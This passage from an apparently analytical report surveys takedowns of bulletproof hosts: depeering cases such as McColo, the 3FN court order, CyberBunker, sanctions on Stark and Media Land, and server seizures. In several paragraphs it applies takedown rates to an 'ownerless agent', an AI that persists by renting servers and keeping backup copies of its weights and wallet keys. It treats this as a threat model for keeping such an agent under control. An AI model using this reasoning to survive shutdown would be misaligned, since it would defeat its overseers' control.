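For these customers, losing a server was a routine expense. Providers would have to shut servers down faster to make it a serious one. A 31-day lease at $174 costs $5.60 a day if it runs to the end, but $58 a day if the provider shuts the server down after three days. Customers could respond with even shorter leases, or use accounts they don't pay for, as Amazon says Funnull did.

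A takedown does more damage when it removes something the customer can't replace for a few dollars, such as data without a backup or a well-known domain name. MaxiDed's customers paid into a dollar balance before ordering, so the 2018 police action presumably cost them any unspent money. It also gave investigators the customers' contact details, payment records and server addresses. The merchants probably lost only what MaxiDed owed them, and could offer the same servers on another marketplace.

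These records also give a rough estimate of the takedown rate in the inequality for a self-sustaining agent. Providers removed 19 percent of the riskiest servers during leases of about a month, so $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ was roughly 0.2 per server per month. A customer with ten such servers would have had to replace about two a month. An ownerless agent could afford that if it could run on cheap machines and kept copies of its files elsewhere. The agent's own takedown rate could be very different, though. Providers removed MaxiDed's servers after complaints about abuse, while an agent might attract no complaints or might have investigators actively looking for it.

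## Cutting a host's connection to the internet

MaxiDed's suppliers had to remove its servers one at a time. But the upstream providers of a monolithic host can take all of its servers offline at once by refusing to carry its traffic, which is apparently how RBN disappeared in November 2007. Four more hosts lost their connections between September 2008 and March 2010, though three of them found a new carrier, at least briefly.

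### How depeering works

An investigator first has to collect evidence and send it to the host's upstream providers, the networks that carry its traffic. Public routing data show who they are, so an investigator can list them within minutes. Each provider should get the same file, with the addresses of the criminal servers, what each server does, and the complaints the host has ignored. The file has to show a pattern of abuse, because one phishing page seldom justifies disconnecting a whole network.

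A carrier cuts off a host by shutting down the BGP session between their routers. The carrier's router then deletes the routes it received over that session and sends its neighbours a withdrawal message for each block of addresses. A neighbour switches to another path to the block if it has one. Otherwise, it deletes the route and passes the withdrawal on. If the host had no other carrier, routers across the world lose their paths to it within minutes and discard any traffic addressed to it.

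If one carrier disconnects a host that has a second carrier, the routes through the second carrier still work. The host's customers may notice a short interruption and perhaps a slower connection. Every carrier therefore has to disconnect the host, preferably on the same day, because a host with advance warning can sign up with a new carrier.

If each carrier has a 70 percent chance of dropping a host within a week of seeing the evidence, and each decides independently, a host with one carrier has a 30 percent chance of staying online, a host with two has a 51 percent chance, and a host with five has an 83 percent chance. Real carriers influence one another, and a newspaper story can push all of them to act at once, so a host with several carriers may be less likely to stay online than this.

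Depeering also works only if the carriers have a reputation to lose and the host runs its own network. No carrier will disconnect Amazon because Funnull rents servers there, and none would disconnect a large hosting company because an ownerless agent was running on one of its servers.

### Atrivo, September 2008

Atrivo, a Californian host also called Intercage, had lost all but one of its upstream providers by mid-September 2008. The remaining provider was Pacific Internet Exchange (PIE), a small San Francisco carrier that Sachs (2008) described to the NANOG mailing list on 12 September as "a new willing partner".

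On the morning of 17 September, Spamhaus listed a block of 1,024 addresses belonging to PIE itself. In the listing, which Ramasubramanian (2008) reproduced in *Atrivo/Intercage*, Spamhaus accused PIE of carrying two well-known spammers before and said it hoped PIE had not knowingly taken on Atrivo. PIE disconnected Atrivo three days later.

Emil Kacperski, who ran Atrivo, thought the large carrier NTT was responsible. In *Atrivo/Intercage*, Kacperski (2008) wrote that he had received no complaints for a few weeks and believed NTT had put heavy pressure on PIE. When he contacted NTT's security staff, they told him that their contract was with PIE. PIE's own reasons are not on record, so either the listing or pressure from NTT may have mattered more. Atrivo had one small carrier left, which depended on other companies to accept its mail and traffic.

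One subscriber replied to Kacperski that dozens of transit sellers in the same building would want his business if he had really removed the criminals. Spamhaus later dated Atrivo's shutdown to October, so Atrivo may have found another carrier for a while.

Some of the addresses on its network came back faster. On 21 September Ferguson (2008), in *Atrivo/Intercage*, warned that many of them had already moved to a network called Cernel. In a further post, Ferguson listed five blocks, 2,560 addresses in all, that Atrivo's AS no longer announced. Cernel was announcing a block of 4,096 addresses, 85.255.112.0/20, that included every one of them. The recorded path to that block was

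$$12654 \leftarrow 3257 \leftarrow 36445,$$

where 36445 is Cernel's AS number, 3257 is Tiscali's, and 12654 belongs to the network that observed the route. A server in that block could thus keep its old address and become reachable again as soon as somebody connected it to Cernel. Tiscali was Cernel's only upstream provider, so the next complaint had to go to the same company that had reportedly cut off RBN a year earlier.

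Other customers went to McColo, a host in San Jose. According to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, investigators reported that many of the command servers they found at McColo had previously been at Atrivo.

### McColo, November 2008

McColo had American addresses and servers, but Spamhaus said it was controlled from Moscow. The operators of several of the largest spam botnets kept their command servers at McColo.

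Paul Ferguson and nine other researchers had investigated McColo for years. Ferguson told Computerworld that they had complained through the proper channels and that McColo responded with a "shell game", perhaps changing the IP address of a single domain (*Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate*). Brian Krebs of the Washington Post then spent four months gathering data from security companies. He took the findings to McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric (Claburn, 2008, *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*).

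Both dropped McColo on Tuesday 11 November. At about 4:30 p.m. Eastern time, the volume of spam worldwide fell by well over half.

The carriers could have acted sooner. In *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs, 2008), Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric said there had been "no compelling overall picture" until the Post supplied one. Ng said the company checked spam blocklists, but these would not have flagged servers that sent no spam themselves. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, doubted that either carrier had been unaware. Spamhaus's warnings about McColo over several years support his view. However, someone who handles complaints about one address at a time could easily miss what ten researchers needed two years to document. The prospect of a story in a national newspaper was also new and may have prompted the carriers to act, but Global Crossing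 refused to discuss its reasons.

McColo got back online on Saturday 15 November, when a bandwidth reseller, Giglinx, connected it to the San Jose node of Telia, a large European carrier. Spamhaus assumed that the reseller hadn't heard the news. Telia cancelled the connection after complaints. Spamhaus said this happened within a few hours, while the security firm FireEye said it happened on Sunday.

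Even this short return helped some of McColo's customers. Infected computers keep trying to contact their command server, and if it answers, it can direct them to a new server elsewhere. FireEye estimated that the Rustock botnet's operators regained control of 10,000 to 15,000 of their roughly 100,000 machines that weekend. Kirk (2008), in *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet*, also reported that botnet operators used the time to preserve their operations.

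Telia's withdrawal did not remove every route to McColo. *McColo* (Kuenzler, 2008) reports that on the Sunday evening the Swiss carrier Init7 was still receiving routes through an exchange point in Los Angeles, where a shared server passes routes among all the connected networks. Kuenzler filtered them out and suggested that the exchange's operator disconnect McColo too. Someone checking a shutdown should therefore look at exchange points as well as the host's paid carriers.

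McColo stayed offline because both of its carriers cut it off on the same day and Telia quickly did the same. If the researchers had warned other carriers and resellers in San Jose beforehand, Rustock's operators might not have regained access that weekend, but a wider warning could also have reached McColo.

### 3FN, June 2009

The next case, against another host in San Jose, went through a court. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, accused Pricewert, which traded as 3FN, of recruiting criminal customers, ignoring complaints about them, and moving them to other addresses to avoid detection. The FTC also alleged that servers at 3FN controlled more than 4,500 malicious programs. It filed chat logs in which senior employees and botnet operators discussed how to configure the botnets. Investigators of bulletproof hosts usually lack such evidence that a host knew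 what its customers were doing.

The FTC acted within weeks of receiving the information, according to Menn (2009), in *US shuts 'criminal' internet service provider*. Criminal investigators were working in parallel and wanted to seize hardware and logs by surprise, so the FTC asked a federal judge to act before 3FN knew about the case. The judge agreed on 2 June. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) required much more than a disconnection:

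- Data centres had to unplug 3FN's machines from every network, secure the area around them and suspend 3FN's access credentials.
- Upstream providers had to stop its service, suspend the addresses they had assigned to it, and not give those addresses to anyone else.
- Both had to keep their records about 3FN and could not warn it.
- 3FN had to leave its assets untouched and hand over its business records, apart from protected customer data, within 48 hours.

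The order also applied to any data centre or carrier that learned of it and kept serving 3FN. Such a supplier became one of 3FN's "representatives" and was bound by the same prohibitions.

The judge said 3FN got no hearing first because it operated through maildrops and shell companies, its owners were abroad, and it would probably move the malicious code or warn its customers if it heard about the case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California then issued its *Preliminary Injunction* (2009) on 15 June and made the ban permanent in May 2010. According to the FTC (2010), a court-appointed receiver was to sell the seized servers, and 3FN had to pay $1.08 million.

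The FTC's case worked because 3FN's servers and carriers were in the United States, even though its owners were out of reach. A carrier has little reason to defy a judge for one customer. The FTC also needed less proof than a prosecutor. A federal official had told Krebs that it was difficult to build a case that would convince a jury of McColo's complicity, but in a civil case the FTC only had to give a judge "good cause to believe" that 3FN was breaking the law.

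### Troyak, March 2010

Troyak was a small network, apparently in Kazakhstan, that sold internet connections to other networks. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that it served at least six smaller networks, which hosted many command servers for Zeus, a kit for stealing banking passwords. The Register's *Zeus botnets suffer mighty blow after ISP taken offline* (2010) reported that two Eastern European carriers disconnected Troyak on 9 March 2010. The number of active Zeus command servers fell from 249 to 181.

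Troyak found a new upstream provider the next day, the security firm Kaspersky told ITWeb. The Register (2010) identified one new carrier as RTCOMM of Moscow and reported that about 30 of some 100 disconnected servers were reachable again. A researcher with the Zeus Tracker project said the servers' owners could now regain control of their botnets and move the stolen data to a safer place. Roman Hüssy, the project's founder, thought many of them had no backup servers elsewhere because they had trusted their hosts' claim to be bulletproof. One day of reconnection could be enough for those customers to set up backup servers.

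Troyak kept finding new carriers after others dropped it. CIO's *After weeklong fight, rogue ISP Troyak struggles for life* describes a fight involving network providers in 12 countries. On Sunday night, Troyak's operators apparently broke into servers in Latvia and connected through an academic network, until Latvian police helped stop them. On Monday Troyak appeared to have two new upstream providers, but by Wednesday it was offline again. An administrator of Zeus Tracker expected it to stay offline because every provider now knew its name.

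But Troyak's operators could change the network's name, and a carrier that had refused Troyak might not recognise it under the new one. A new network in St Petersburg called SAINTVPN was already carrying some of Troyak's former traffic, and researchers suspected that the same people ran it.

Troyak was also only one of several providers. eWEEK's *RSA Reveals Cyber-crime Infrastructure Behind Zeus Trojan* reports that the security firm RSA found five upstream providers, including Troyak, around eight bulletproof networks. RSA suspected that this arrangement was meant to keep the eight networks online if any one provider failed. About 180 Zeus servers were still running when Troyak went offline for the last time in CIO's account. Carriers with a reputation to protect could isolate Troyak, but its customers needed only one of their several connections to stay online, and some of the networks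 supplying those connections seem to have existed for that purpose.

### Objections to private disconnection

Police may lose evidence when a carrier acts without them. Spamhaus welcomed McColo's shutdown but assumed that the shutdown had sidelined any criminal investigation of McColo's customers. In NANOG's *McColo* (2008), Nick Newman contrasted the carriers' quick action with a police search that would collect hundreds of terabytes and take years. Another subscriber replied that the two were compatible.

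Disconnecting a server doesn't destroy its data, and its owner cannot delete files remotely while the connection is down. McColo's machines were still in the same building a week later, where police could have seized them. But investigators certainly lose the chance to watch the criminals at work. Dutch police tapped MaxiDed's main server for more than two years, and a premature shutdown would have ended that surveillance. The 3FN order protected the other evidence by securing the machines and records before anyone could tell the owners.

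Private disconnection also happens without a hearing. In an exchange quoted in *McColo* (Heutte, 2008), Kee Hinckley asked whether anyone had tried to involve the police before the shutdown. Paul Ferguson replied that Hinckley shouldn't assume nobody had, and that carriers may end a service if they think the customer has broken the contract. Ferguson was probably right on both points. Krebs's federal source confirmed that the authorities had been investigating McColo, and carriers' contracts can give them wide discretion to disconnect customers. For example, PIE could end a peering agreement for no reason with 30 days' notice, or suspend it immediately over a serious problem (Owen, 2008, *New Intercage upstream*).

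However, a contract between a carrier and a host does not protect the host's lawful customers. The day after PIE disconnected Atrivo, Kacperski wrote that he felt sorry for his customers. A NANOG subscriber asked in reply whether the loyal, legitimate ones would get refunds. Advance notice would have let these customers move in time, but the criminals would have moved too. The 3FN judge accepted that argument for secrecy but scheduled a hearing 13 days later, at which 3FN could have disputed the order. McColo, which nobody had charged with a crime, had no comparable opportunity.

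A carrier is also badly placed to judge its customers. Ng said that Hurricane Electric did not inspect customers' traffic because privacy laws forbade it. It therefore had to rely on outsiders, who make mistakes. Detektor (2026) interviewed Aleksandr Yenakiyev, whose Belgrade hosting firm, Cipher Operations, was on a Spamhaus blocklist. Yenakiyev called Spamhaus "a questionable source of authority" and blamed his firm's reputation on leased addresses that somebody else had abused. He has an interest in saying so, and the security firm Intrinsec thought it highly probable that Cipher Operations was an Iranian bulletproof host under a new name. But leased addresses often change hands, so a carrier should ask for evidence about a host's current servers before disconnecting it.

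These objections are reasons to seek a court order where one is available quickly. They are weaker where the host and its owners are abroad, no court is likely to act, and several independent researchers have documented the same ongoing abuse. In that situation, refusing to judge also harms the victims.

### aurologic and carriers that wait for an order

Some carriers refuse to judge as a matter of policy. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, examined aurologic, a carrier in Langen, Germany. It found more than a dozen suspected criminal hosts among the networks that used aurologic's connections, and several had hardly any other way to reach the internet:

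| Host | Address blocks it announced | Share carried through aurologic |
|---|---|---|
| Global-Data System IT Corporation | 11 | All |
| Femo IT Solutions | 2 | All |
| Railnet | 19 | About 95% |
| Aeza International | Not stated | About half |

The first two hosts were easier to disconnect than McColo, which had two carriers. aurologic alone could have taken either host offline, at least until that host found a replacement carrier.

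These hosts often changed names but kept the same carrier. Somebody used forged papers to register an autonomous system (AS) in the name of metaspinner net, an uninvolved Hamburg software company. In October 2025, when that network had at least 76 command servers, its twelve address blocks moved to another name and Railnet began to announce them. Both networks got their connections from aurologic. A blocklist entry for the old AS number would have missed the new one, but an investigator who contacted aurologic would have reached the carrier for both.

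Aeza had come to aurologic in 2024, after the British company DataCamp ended its contract with Aeza. The United States sanctioned Aeza International in July 2025 and Britain did so in September, yet aurologic was still carrying part of its traffic in November. According to Vejnbender, the EU had not sanctioned Aeza by December.

aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, rejects the criticism. When Spamhaus said in April 2025 that aurologic had a considerable history of helping bulletproof hosts, Hofmann replied that it had no such history and that its staff handled abuse reports according to the law. After the American sanctions, he said that the company's customer was not Aeza Group LLC. Recorded Future confirmed this from routing data, but the customer it did find, Aeza International, was on the same sanctions list. In 2024 Hofmann had told the German newsroom Correctiv that only a formal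 approach from the authorities would make him act. He said that he could "kick everyone out", but that he would eventually have no sales left.

The legal part of this defence looks strong. According to Recorded Future, EU and German law does not require a carrier to monitor its customers, only to respond once it actually knows of illegal use. aurologic's terms follow the same approach. The company checks a complaint, forwards it to the customer, and may null-route the address if the customer has not fixed the problem within 24 hours. Blocking single addresses does little against a host that can give the customer another one.

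Hofmann's claim of neutrality is less convincing. DataCamp's example shows that a carrier can drop such a customer, and Hofmann's remark about sales suggests that money also played a part. Still, Recorded Future could not establish why so many of these hosts chose aurologic, and its evidence that the company ignored complaints comes from forum users' anecdotes. Recorded Future showed that aurologic kept serving hosts after public warnings, but not that it set out to help criminals.

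Publicity led carriers to disconnect RBN and McColo, but by the end of 2025 it had not led aurologic to stop connecting criminal hosts. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* described criminal hosts that survived sanctions and police pressure, often with aurologic's connections. In November 2026, *Bulletproof Hosting Watch* (kevlar-agent, 2026), a machine-compiled weekly summary, included both aurologic and Aeza on its watch list. The events it recorded from Aeza's network fell from 8,835 to zero in one week. A carrier could have dropped Aeza, but the coverage of the summary's sensors varies from week to week, and a network can stop scanning others while its websites stay online. Only routing data would show whether Aeza had lost its connection.

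## Raids, server seizures and sanctions

aurologic's chief executive wanted a formal approach from the authorities before he disconnected anyone. The authorities can do more than write to a carrier. Police can seize a host's machines, and governments can make it a crime to do business with the host.

### CyberBunker

In 1995 a Dutchman named Herman-Johan Xennt bought a former NATO bunker near Kloetinge, in the southern Netherlands. He and his partners ran a hosting company, CyberBunker, from it, and their early customers were mostly pornography sites. After a fire in 2002, the authorities found an ecstasy laboratory in the bunker. Three men went to prison for it, and the town refused the company a business licence. CyberBunker moved its servers to ordinary buildings, some of them in Amsterdam, but kept advertising the bunker for years.

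The company offered to host everything except child pornography and anything related to terrorism, and promised to keep servers online "no matter what". A bunker does little to secure that promise, because the host still needs carriers. In October 2011 Spamhaus asked the Dutch carrier A2B to cut CyberBunker off for serving spammers. A2B blocked only one address. Spamhaus then blocklisted all of A2B's addresses, and A2B dropped CyberBunker but complained to the Dutch police that Spamhaus was extorting it. This is the kind of pressure on suppliers that Arnold describes, but it didn't put CyberBunker out of business.

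In March 2013, shortly after Spamhaus put CyberBunker on its blocklist, attackers flooded Spamhaus's servers with up to 300 gigabits a second, about three times the largest publicly known attack until then. Spanish police arrested CyberBunker's spokesman, Sven Olaf Kamphuis, at the request of the Dutch authorities. He spent 55 days in custody and later received a suspended sentence of 240 days.

That same year the company bought a second bunker, in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. By 2015 German investigators had a warrant to tap its traffic. Its alleged customers included several drug markets on the darknet, which users reach through Tor. According to the indictment, one of them, Flugsvamp, handled about 90 percent of Sweden's online drug trade. Police also placed an undercover gardener and a cleaner in the bunker. In September 2019 they lured Xennt and his staff outside, and about 600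 officers moved in. Police arrested seven people.

Prosecutors charged eight people, including Xennt, with forming a criminal organisation and with aiding the crimes customers committed on the servers. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted all eight on the first charge and acquitted them on the second. It sent seven of them to prison for at least 28 months each. Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the judgment in 2023.

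Years of wiretapping, undercover staff and a building full of servers did not provide enough evidence to convict the operators of helping with their customers' crimes. The prosecutors succeeded because German law also punishes people for setting up an organisation whose purpose is crime. A country without a similar offence might have had to release the operators.

### What outsiders could see of CyberBunker

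In *CyberBunker 2.0*, Daniel Kopp, Eric Strehle and Oliver Hohlfeld examined whether someone without a warrant could have recognised CyberBunker. They identified three blocks of its addresses, 2,304 in all, and checked archived routing tables from June 2013 until the raid. Each block kept the same upstream providers throughout, so a routing-based detector such as ASwatch would have had little to find. Two of the blocks used the same carrier, Init7 (AS13030), which had filtered out McColo's routes in 2008.

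The websites did look odd. Domain records from 2016 to 2019 connected 1,159 domains to CyberBunker, and 18 addresses hosted nearly 70 percent of them. The researchers found old copies of 468 of the sites and sorted them by hand. The largest group, 152 sites, consisted of blogs with automatically generated text meant to attract visitors. Another 112 domains were parked, and only 33 sites sold drugs. The drug count leaves out darknet markets, which don't use ordinary domain names.

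The researchers also obtained traffic records from a large carrier and a large internet exchange for six weeks in the summer of 2019. These showed 18.9 terabytes going to and from CyberBunker. The study gives the average rate as 4.5 megabits per second, which is a mistake:

$$\frac{18.9 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{42 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds}} \approx 42 \text{ megabits per second.}$$

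Even the corrected figure is less than many household connections can carry, although it excludes any traffic that avoided both observation points. A host can therefore be very important to criminals while carrying little data.

Web servers usually send a mixture of very small packets and packets of around 1,300 to 1,500 bytes. Unlike two large hosting companies used for comparison, CyberBunker sent many packets of 200 to 300 bytes. These went to about 400 small networks and may have been commands to infected computers. Somebody at CyberBunker was also scanning the equivalent of more than 22 million addresses for routers with a security hole.

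Kopp and his colleagues already knew that CyberBunker was criminal when they looked for something unusual about it. They compared it with only two other hosts and could not calculate how many honest networks would show the same pattern. Packet sizes might help an investigator decide which network to examine, but few investigators can get records of them from a carrier.

In a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Karim Lalji studied traffic that was still reaching the seized addresses after the raid. He used honeypots, decoy machines that record whoever contacts them. According to *CyberBunker 2.0*, his work confirmed that the bunker had contained command servers for several botnets. The police had removed those servers, but the computers in the botnets were still infected. Anyone who later obtained the addresses might have been able to send those computers commands,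 as Rustock's operators did during McColo's weekend online. Investigators who seize a host's servers should therefore also keep its addresses from passing to a new user too soon.

### What sanctions forbid, and whom they bind

Sanctions put pressure on the people who deal with a host. US sanctions freeze any assets the host has within US jurisdiction and bar Americans and American companies from doing business with it. heise online's *Bulletproof Hosting Providers Targeted by Law Enforcement* points out that banks elsewhere may face sanctions themselves if they work with a listed host, which gives them reason to comply too. An EU listing freezes assets in the EU and bars anyone there, as well as EU citizens and companies abroad, from making money or "economic resources" available to the listed person, even indirectly.

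A carrier that knowingly keeps selling service to a listed host risks prosecution, so a listing can work like a disconnection order to every supplier in the sanctioning government's territory, even though neither kind of sanction orders carriers to disconnect anybody. The government can list a host without first convincing a judge, which the FTC had to do in the 3FN case. A supplier outside the territory can ignore the listing, as aurologic did in Aeza's case.

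In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host they accused of serving the ransomware group LockBit. The same week, Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline. The sanctions made it harder for Zservers to rent new servers in the three countries, but they would not have shut down the Amsterdam servers on their own.

A host can get around sanctions quickly. After the US sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, Aeza moved part of its network to a British company called Hypercore, according to the US Treasury. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore too that November.

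The November sanctions also covered Media Land, a bulletproof host in St Petersburg. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, they also covered a sister company, two subsidiaries (one a data centre) and three people by name. Britain joined all of these sanctions and Australia joined some. If Media Land's owner sets up another company, Americans still may not do business with him.

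The owner is Alexander Volosovik, better known as yalishanda. American officials had been investigating him and his associates since 2019, CyberScoop reports. A grand jury indicted Volosovik, two associates and two companies in December 2024, but the charges stayed secret until 14 July 2026. Prosecutors allege that criminal groups used the companies' services against 42 victims in 21 states and caused losses of more than $62 million. The defendants have not stood trial. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information, mainly about links between the defendants and foreign governments.

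Russia does not extradite its citizens, so an American court may never try them. A Moscow court put Volosovik under house arrest in 2026, and it is the first court known to have restricted his freedom. The sanctions had already been in force for five months when he dropped out of sight that April, so the Russian case probably did more than the sanctions to interrupt his service.

Sanctions can also follow a seizure. In May 2026, European police took down the servers of First VPN Service, which hid ransomware gangs' locations. The United States sanctioned the service and its administrator in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). When the seizure comes first, nobody can use a leaked sanctions list to move the servers in time, and the later sanctions make it harder for the operator to rebuild. The European Union sanctioned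 Stark Industries before any seizure.

### Stark Industries and the leaked listing

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, founded Stark Industries Solutions in Britain on 10 February 2022. The company was largely a shell. Ivan Neculiti described it as a "white label" brand that resellers used to sell the services of the brothers' Moldovan company, PQ.Hosting. According to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*, Stark's customers were in effect PQ.Hosting's customers.

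Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) was using Stark's servers to flood European websites with traffic. Criminals and state-backed hackers also used the servers. Stark reportedly hosted sites for the Russian disinformation campaign Doppelgänger, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026).

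The EU had a legal basis for acting against such a company from October 2024, when it adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), on Russia's "destabilising activities". The listing itself followed seven months later, and took effect as soon as the Council of the European Union (2025) published it. But the names had already leaked:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
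| 13 April 2025 | Most of Stark's Russian address blocks pass to UFO Hosting, a Russian company two months old |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers will face sanctions |
| 13 May | A new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in RIPE NCC's database |
| 16 May | Stark's AS number is in the name of PQ Hosting Plus |
| 20 May | The EU lists Stark and the two brothers |
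| 29 May | PQ.Hosting becomes THE.Hosting, and address blocks start moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch company |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own AS number |

The April transfers came before the leak, so the brothers may have already expected sanctions or had another reason to separate their Russian business. The company registered five days after the leak is much harder to explain as a coincidence.

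RIPE NCC freezes the registrations of listed holders, but by 20 May Stark's AS number was no longer in Stark's name. The EU also did not list PQ.Hosting, although the reasons for the listing mention it several times. Some news reports say the EU sanctioned PQ.Hosting too, but Recorded Future found no separate entry for it. An EU freeze covers assets that a listed person controls through another company, but somebody has to prove that control, and the registry is unlikely to do so within days.

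WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment agency, but its search page for vacancies was broken. Krebs on Security obtained company records showing that WorkTitans dated from 2019 and belonged to another company in the town of Almere. A phone number linked that company to Youssef Zinad, a business consultant. Zinad had used an email address at MIRhosting, a Dutch carrier that had long connected Stark to the internet and was not included in the sanctions.

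MIRhosting became WorkTitans' only carrier, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). WorkTitans' entry in RIPE NCC's database named ten neighbouring networks, but networks write their own entries and can list neighbours they have no working connection to. MIRhosting could therefore have taken WorkTitans offline by itself, at least until WorkTitans found another carrier.

Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective", because the servers kept running and the company soon had a new name. A reader who monitors server logs commented on the Krebs article that malicious traffic from Stark's network had fallen sharply and that most of it had moved to unrelated hosts, apparently because customers were nervous. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Recorded Future's finding, since a host can survive sanctions while losing some of its customers.

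### The Dutch raid of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the listing, the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD arrested Zinad and the Russian-born head of MIRhosting, Andrey Nesterenko. Investigators searched three business premises and two data centres and seized more than 800 servers, along with laptops, phones and company records. According to Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026), FIOD suspects the two men of making economic resources available to people and companies on the EU's sanctions list, which is a crime under the Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977.

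Nesterenko denies evading sanctions, saying that he ended all services to the Neculiti brothers when the sanctions came into force and that the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before then. The registry data show addresses moving only from 29 May. FIOD says the infrastructure moved "around the same period" as the listing, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation*. Nesterenko's account could still be true, because a company can sell machines and contracts before anybody updates the registry. The date of the sale may not matter, because supplying the business after 20 May would have been illegal if the brothers still controlled it.

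Nesterenko also told KrebsOnSecurity that Zinad had never been a MIRhosting employee. In 2024, however, he had introduced Zinad as part of the company's legal team. Zinad has not commented publicly.

The other dispute is about attacks on Danish government websites in November 2025. The newspaper de Volkskrant reported, from data it had reviewed, that attackers had used WorkTitans' and MIRhosting's networks more than any others. MIRhosting replied in June that a review of its traffic records had found 4,468 floods in October and November 2025, all aimed at addresses on its network, and no attack traffic leaving it. Nobody outside the company has checked this, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026).

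MIRhosting's review contradicts the newspaper but does not address the sanctions charge, which concerns who received the service. The CyberBunker court would not convict the operators of aiding their customers' crimes. The main benefit of the EU listing may be that the Dutch prosecutors don't need to prove that Nesterenko knew about any attack. They need to show that he and Zinad knowingly supplied people on a published list. Neither man had been convicted when The Next Web updated its article in June.

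MIRhosting says it supplied WorkTitans only with space, power and a connection, and had no access to customers' data. After the raid it suspended these services while it investigated.

### Hardware, data, money and people

The East Netherlands cybercrime team had also seized about 250 physical servers, which contained thousands of virtual ones, from data centres in The Hague and Zoetermeer six months earlier, on 12 November 2025. The host, which the police did not name, had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022, according to Police Netherlands' *Thousands of servers seized in massive cybercrime investigation* (2025). The police also said the company served only criminals. They can hardly have known this about every customer before examining the disks, but a host of that size that was merely careless would normally come up in far fewer investigations.

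These actions removed different things:

| Action | Hardware | Data | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBunker raid, 2019 | The bunker's servers | Seized with the servers | None reported | Seven arrests, later prison terms |
| EU listing of Stark, May 2025 | None | None | Assets in the EU frozen | None |
| Dutch police seizure, November 2025 | About 250 servers | Seized with the servers | None reported | No arrests announced |
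| Media Land sanctions and charges, 2025–2026 | None reported | None reported | Assets in the US and Britain frozen | Three people charged, none in US custody |
| FIOD raid, May 2026 | More than 800 servers | Seized with the servers | None reported | Two arrests |

A host loses most from a hardware seizure if it owns the hardware. When police seize a machine that an agile host has rented, the legitimate provider loses the machine and the host loses a few weeks' rent. A seizure still lasts longer than a disconnection, which a new carrier can reverse, as Giglinx briefly did for McColo. Seizing a domain name leaves the servers running. The US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) announced a seizure of this kind in the case of the host Virtualine.

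Data is harder to replace than hardware. After the FIOD raid, THE.Hosting's customers received a message that the data on their servers was lost and could not be recovered. Those without a backup may have lost their whole operation. The same would happen to an ownerless agent that kept its weights and wallet keys only on one machine. Investigators also have the disks and can use any unencrypted ones to find the customers.

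Some of those customers were probably innocent. PQ.Hosting had advertised widely, and one reader of Krebs on Security had prepaid for a year without knowing about its reputation. Police can also seize servers from providers that aren't known as bulletproof. In 2026 Dutch police seized a server belonging to the Italian provider Autistici/Inventati at the request of the United States. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request* describes the objection that American terrorism sanctions were now extending to European networks.

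Frozen money is the hardest of the four to assess, because none of these governments has published how much it froze. A host that keeps its savings in Russia and takes cryptocurrency may have very little in a Western bank. Sanctions can still raise its costs, because if suppliers in Europe and the United States refuse to serve it, it has to rent through front companies, which charge for the risk.

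Arrests disrupt a host most, because its owners know the customers, the passwords and the suppliers who ask no questions. Volosovik's customers scattered after he disappeared, although nobody had announced a seizure of his servers. But arrests require police who are willing and able to reach the owners. The Neculiti brothers, whose company prompted the Dutch case, were not among the people arrested.

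Raids, server seizures and sanctions are slow. German investigators tapped CyberBunker's traffic for about four years before the raid, and the American case against Media Land took five years to reach an indictment. By contrast, McColo's carriers disconnected it soon after a reporter sent them his evidence. Cian Heasley of the security firm Acumen Cyber told Bloomberg that rogue hosts benefit from the time police need to shut them down.

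NoName057(16) lost about 100 servers in a Europol operation in July 2025. The 800 servers seized in 2026 are weak evidence that the group quickly rebuilt, although The Next Web took them as a sign of it. They belonged to a hosting business with many customers, and nobody has said how many of them the group used. The Danish attacks of November 2025 came only four months after the Europol operation and are better evidence, if pro-Russian groups did carry them out from those networks.

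## Fast-changing addresses and permissive domain registrars

A raid on a data centre can miss a website's real server if visitors never connect to it directly. Some criminals route visitors through other people's infected computers and keep changing which of them the site's domain name points to, a technique called fast flux. Disconnecting one of those computers removes only a relay, so the website stays up.

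### How fast flux works

When someone opens a website, their internet provider asks the domain's name server for the site's IP address and reuses the answer until its time limit expires. A fast-flux domain may change its address every three to five minutes, according to *Fast Flux* (April 2025), a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency and five other American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. Each address belongs to a machine that relays traffic between the visitor and a hidden server, so the visitor sees only the relay's address.

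In single flux, only the website's addresses change. The name servers stay where they are, and a defender can ask their host to shut them down. In double flux, the name servers change frequently too.

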